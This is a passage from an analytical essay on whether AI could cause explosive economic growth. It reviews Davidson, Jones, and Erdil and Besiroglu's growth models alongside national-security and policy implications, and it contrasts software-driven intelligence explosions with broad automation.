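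A state could also gain a decisive military advantage without any visible change in its GDP. The US Department of Defense spends about $140 billion a year on research, development and testing, which is less than half a percent of US GDP. National accounts mostly value government work at what it costs, so if AI helped weapons laboratories make ten times as many discoveries on the same budget, GDP would hardly move.

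*AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, considers how such a change could affect nuclear deterrence. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles deter attacks because they are very hard to find. Suppose that by 2030 AI speeds up the science of undersea sensing tenfold. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century's worth of progress, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went to sea. The tenfold speed-up is hypothetical, and Cowen's bottlenecks would still apply after the science was done, because a navy would have to build the sensors, test them and spread them across an ocean. But the defender would face bottlenecks too, because submarines are slow to design and replace.

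Small improvements in AI can sometimes have large strategic effects. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military planning, where an attractive move can turn out to be a trap when the opponent responds several steps later. A planner that looks far enough ahead avoids the trap, but may fall into it if it stops even one step short. Gradual improvement in an AI system could therefore give one side a sudden advantage once the system can look far enough ahead to see such traps.

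The speed at which AI capabilities arrive also affects the risk of war. Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one permanently behind the other in AI. If the benefits come gradually, the weaker country has little reason to attack, because it would lose by attacking and can live with being behind. If AI could quickly give its rival a decisive advantage, attacking first becomes more tempting. A country that believes it has time to respond is less likely to strike, so a well-founded belief in slow progress would make the world safer. Forecasts of slow economic growth are weak support for that belief, because the weaker country fears its rival's AI capabilities, and Cowen, Moll and Imas all expect AI capabilities to improve quickly.

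Cybersecurity is the clearest current case of a capability that could advance faster than the economy. Pruet and colleagues use it as their example of "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in narrow areas and ordinary elsewhere. An attack on a computer network needs no factory or regulator's approval, so few of Cowen's bottlenecks slow the attacker. But hospitals, universities and government offices, which Cowen expects to adopt AI late, would presumably also be late to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. Slow diffusion could then leave a state with less time, because attackers would have better tools for years before many of their targets did. Pruet and colleagues report that models are improving rapidly in this area, but they don't show that the balance between attack and defence has shifted.

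Moll and Imas's fourth assumption adds another complication. If AI-driven attacks destroyed enough economic value, growth would be low *because* AI was dangerous. A finance minister looking only at growth figures might conclude that little had happened.

### What governments can do about slow adoption

If diffusion is slow, a lead in AI depends on using it as well as inventing it, much as advocates of adoption-first strategies argue. Many of the national security leaders whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought adoption would be decisive for armed forces too. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Another expert said officials had enough information about AI but lacked a "visceral" belief in it. Pruet and colleagues recommend giving officials safe places to experiment and train with AI.

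Pruet and colleagues also suggest measuring how quickly a country could redirect its computing power in an emergency. A country with more chips could still lose out in a crisis to a rival that had connected its smaller supply to its armed forces and intelligence agencies. Contracts, security clearances and training take time, so a government would need to start on them well before a crisis.

The last row of the table suggests that efforts to raise economic growth should focus on the slow parts of the economy. Once AI has made software ten times as productive, doubling the productivity of care raises output by a further 83%, compared with 9% for another tenfold gain in software. Governments run or pay for much of the slow part of the economy, including the agencies that approve drugs, so they can work on many of these bottlenecks directly.

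## When do growth models predict explosive growth?

Most growth models predict explosive growth if AI can do nearly all human work and is cheap enough for the economy to keep building more of it. Cowen's bottlenecks come largely from work that people still have to do, so they matter less as that work shrinks. But a government can't use these models to predict whether or when such AI will arrive.

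### The loop that broke around 1880

Growth has been steady in the leading economies for over a century, but over the past 10,000 years it has sped up. According to Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to reach 3%. Simply extending this pattern would give 30% a year within a few decades.

Davidson explains the acceleration with a feedback loop in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop was powerful because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A country that doubles its workers and machines can run a second copy of every workshop, which doubles output. If its technology improves as well, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns, and it makes each round of growth faster than the last.

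Around 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. More output no longer led to more people, so the feedback loop between them broke and growth stopped accelerating. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, because an economy could again increase its labour by investing output.

The evidence for this history is suggestive but thin. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC, as the loop predicts. But most papers on very long-run growth describe a single jump around the industrial revolution. Davidson thinks the loop is probably an important part of the explanation but not all of it.

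A model by Davidson's colleague David Roodman extends the past growth trend, and its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043. But it assumes that more output still produces more people, and models of this kind imply that the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year. Davidson does not simply extend the trend. He expects growth to slow without advanced AI, because technological progress has depended on a rising number of researchers and population growth is falling.

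Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplies a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-third chance that it then causes explosive growth (0.30 × 1/3 = 0.10). Both inputs are minimums, and in an appendix Davidson gives his own probability of explosive growth by 2100 as about 30%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites this last figure as if it were conditional on advanced AI arriving, but it also accounts for the possibility that advanced AI doesn't arrive.

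### Signs of an explosion in 2021 and 2026

In 2021, Davidson was somewhat sceptical that explosive growth would come within two decades. He reasoned that if it were close, some sector that could later make up most of the economy should already be growing at around 30% a year. He found none, though he allowed that the rapid growth of machine learning might be an early sign. The economist William Nordhaus had run seven tests on American data up to 2014. Five suggested that the economy was not moving towards explosive growth, and two suggested that it might get there around 2100.

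The chip industry is now growing by well over 30% a year. World chip sales in August 2026 were 144.3% higher than a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *Global chip sales top $1 trillion in first eight months of 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reports that WSTS, an industry statistics body, expects sales of $1.8 trillion in 2026 and 44.1% more in 2027, mostly from memory chips. Spending on chip-making equipment in the third quarter was 45% higher than a year earlier, according to the trade association SEMI (2026).

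Sales of $1.8 trillion equal roughly 1.5% of gross world product. If they kept growing by 44% a year while everything else grew by 3%, they would match the rest of the world economy in about 12 years. This calculation illustrates how quickly a small sector can become large, and is not a forecast.

These figures weaken Davidson's reason for doubt but don't remove it. Explosive growth is measured after inflation, and higher prices probably explain much of the rise in sales, since chipmakers can hardly have more than doubled their production in a year. The loop also requires AI to produce the output that pays for more AI. So far, much of the money for data centres comes instead from investors and companies that expect AI to do this.

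### A sceptical review

Benjamin Jones, an economist who has written about AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, reviewed Davidson's report and called 30% growth "very unlikely". He doubts that history offers a precedent. A rise from 3% to 30% would match an earlier tenfold rise only if ancient growth was 0.3%, and that figure is a guess. If ancient growth was 0.03%, the earlier rise was a hundredfold. He argues that we can be confident only that growth increased by about 3 percentage points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3% growth. His reply is a good argument against dismissing 30% growth out of hand, but it doesn't give a reason to expect it.

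Jones's stronger objection applies even if AI can do every task. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster, and might make traffic worse. Faster travel requires new inventions, which require experiments. If physicists needed a bigger particle collider to test an AI's theories, they would have to wait years for it to be built. Jones also expects the owners and workers in displaced industries to fight the changes politically.

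Davidson suggested a route that needs less invention. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while average world output per person was about $10,000. Raising everyone to that level would multiply output a hundredfold using existing products. Jones answered that poor countries mostly lag because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and that nobody had explained how AI would solve those problems.

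Jones's and Davidson's views were closer by the end of their exchange. Jones finds a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it, which would make people 250 billion times richer, and Davidson agrees that explosive growth becomes less plausible the longer it has to last.

### Three ways to reach 30%

Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments for explosive growth. One relies on increasing returns, like Davidson's loop. Output Y depends on the level of technology, A, and on K, the stock of everything the economy can build more of, which includes AI workers once AI can replace people:

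Y = A × K^β

The exponent β measures how much output rises when K grows. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. If β is less than 1, output less than doubles, because land or some other input is scarce. Research improves A. The parameter λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research spending, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. In the long run, doubling research spending multiplies A by 2^(λ/φ), so doubling both research spending and K multiplies output by 2^(λ/φ + β). If λ/φ + β is greater than 1, output more than doubles. That allows even more investment, and growth keeps accelerating.

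For the American economy, λ/φ is about 0.32, according to estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so the condition holds when β exceeds 0.68. It does not hold today, because an economy can invest in more machines but not in more people. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that machines account for about 30% of production, which makes β about 0.3 and the sum 0.62. If AI could do all human work and nothing else were scarce, β would be 1, and doubling the inputs would multiply output by 2.5. So growth can accelerate even though ideas are getting harder to find. Even when the condition holds, some input may run short before growth reaches 30%.

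Another argument works even if technology stops improving, provided that AI workers are cheap. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of the computing needed to do one person's job, and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Erdil and Besiroglu start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, that much computing cost about $15,000, so a saving rate of 20% would be enough, which is normal for a Western country.

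This result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computing it takes to match a brain. In the model, growth is proportional to s ÷ c^0.7. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, which Erdil and Besiroglu also consider possible, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth drops from 30% to about 6%. Falling prices could make up the difference, since computing costs were halving about every two and a half years and at that rate would fall tenfold in a little over eight. But the calculation leaves out the cost of robots and the rise in chip prices that a rush to build AI workers would cause. If AI hardware loses around 30% of its value each year, the economy would have to save about 40% of its output instead of 20%.

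The remaining argument allows for tasks that AI can't do. Let f be the share of tasks that AI cannot do cheaply, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Define ρ as (σ − 1) ÷ σ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and a more negative ρ means more severe bottlenecks. If AI does all the other tasks in practically unlimited amounts, output is multiplied by

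f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, output rises a hundredfold. A factor of ten comes from moving all the workers and other resources into the tenth of tasks that are not automated. The other factor of ten comes from the automated tasks, which are now plentiful and partly make up for the scarce ones. At a steady rate, growth exceeds 30% a year only if the hundredfold rise takes less than about 17.6 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 1.3).

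This table gives the rise in output for other values, with the number of years it would take at 30% growth in brackets:

| Share of tasks AI cannot do (f) | No substitution | ρ = −2 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times (3) | 2.8 times (4) | 4 times (5) | 8 times (8) |
| 25% | 4 times (5) | 8 times (8) | 16 times (11) | 64 times (16) |
| 10% | 10 times (9) | 32 times (13) | 100 times (18) | 1,000 times (26) |

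The economy of programmers and nurses is the top-left case. The formula also helps with a dispute between Jones and Davidson about what would happen if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive. Jones said income would rise by only 50%, while Davidson, using ρ = −0.5, said output would quadruple. Both seem to assume that workers stay in their old tasks. If workers can switch tasks, output at least doubles, and with Davidson's ρ it rises eightfold.

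The formula overstates what AI can do because it assumes that AI's work is unlimited. If AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, even full automation could raise output only tenfold. In 2023, the world's computing hardware could have run at most about 100 million human-level AI workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. Nobody has good evidence about f either, and Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument less robust than the other two.

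### What could prevent it

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Regulation, scarce inputs and slow automation are among the strongest.

Governments could ban unsupervised AI from hospitals and courtrooms, restrict very large training runs, or use copyright law to keep data away from AI companies. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such restrictions to work like nuclear arms control, in which states cooperate imperfectly and some still acquire the weapons. They think regulation as heavy as that of nuclear power is less likely, given the incentives to use AI.

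Land and energy leave a lot of room for growth. People use about a thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, and build on about 1.5% of its habitable land. From these figures, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output could grow about a hundredfold even if nobody learned to use either resource more efficiently. But this calculation limits only the eventual size of the economy, and is little help in estimating how fast builders could put up power plants. The best precedent for speed is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%.

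Automation could also be slow, for example because robotics is hard. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years is only about 12% growth a year. But Erdil and Besiroglu think full automation would come at most 30 to 40 years after AI's first large effects on the economy. They also expect most of the gains to come late, because the last tasks to be automated hold back everything else.

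In the partial-automation formula with ρ = −1, automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by 23%, while going from 80% to 90% quadruples it. If AI took over 2.5% of all tasks each year, finishing in 40 years, growth would start at about 5% a year, reach 11% after two decades, and pass 30% only in the 33rd year. A long period of moderate growth would therefore be weak evidence against a later explosion.

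If each of the nine objections had an independent 15% chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be a 77% chance that at least one would. But Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent, since AI powerful enough to get around one bottleneck could probably get around others. They conclude that if AI can do most or all tasks, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that it would be unreasonable to put the chance below 20%. In their introduction they give even odds without this condition, but they argue only for the conditional estimate.

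### Why the models give no date

A 10% chance of explosive growth, spread evenly from 2021 to 2100, is about 1.3% per decade, and Davidson's personal estimate of 30% is about 4.4% per decade. Governments should not plan with these figures, because the chance is close to zero before AI can do most human work and much higher afterwards.

The dates must come from forecasts of AI itself. Davidson took his from a survey of AI practitioners, a colleague's estimate based partly on the computing power needed to match a brain, and his own earlier report on comparable historical developments. Survey respondents gave about a 30% or 60% chance of AI capable of full automation by 2080, depending on the question's wording. For human-level AI by the same date, the colleague's estimate was about 70% and Davidson's earlier one about 15%. If officials today think there is an even chance of such AI by 2035,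 multiplying by Davidson's one third gives a chance of about 17% that explosive growth follows, and multiplying by Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds gives 25%. Neither calculation shows how many years after 2035 the growth would come.

### Software or broad automation?

Since writing these works, Davidson and Erdil have come to emphasise different kinds of explosion. At Forethought, Davidson has made the case for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software with few extra chips. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue that even if the software loop fizzles out, AI could also speed up progress by designing better chips and helping to manufacture more of them. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and an explosion involving the whole chip industry to spread it across many countries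 and industries.

Erdil expects most of the gains to come from AI doing ordinary jobs. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which he wrote with Matthew Barnett in 2025, estimates that research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett doubt the software loop because AI researchers need both computing power for experiments and good ideas. If the two are as hard to substitute for each other as labour and machines are in American manufacturing (σ = 0.7), a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

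Nobody has measured σ for AI research, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so this comparison is far from conclusive. Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI will automate most ordinary jobs before research, because scientists do much more than abstract reasoning. They judge that only 6 of a medical scientist's 14 typical tasks can be done by abstract reasoning alone. The argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for AI research, since AI researchers don't handle tissue samples or toxic chemicals.

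Governments would need to watch different things under the two views. A software explosion could be well advanced before it affected employment or GDP, so a government would need to know what was happening inside the leading laboratories. A country without such a laboratory might have little influence. With broad automation, waves of job losses would come before explosive growth, and voters would probably demand action. Chips, power plants and robots would matter more than a small lead in algorithms, and governments would have more time to respond.

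Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In the conversation, Erdil put the chance of a software-driven explosion over the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In April 2025, he estimated in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that the full automation of remote work alone was about 20 years away.

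Although they give different odds, Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that governments need a workable plan for AI that could transform the world. Patel says they also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if managing superintelligence is likely to require a global treaty.
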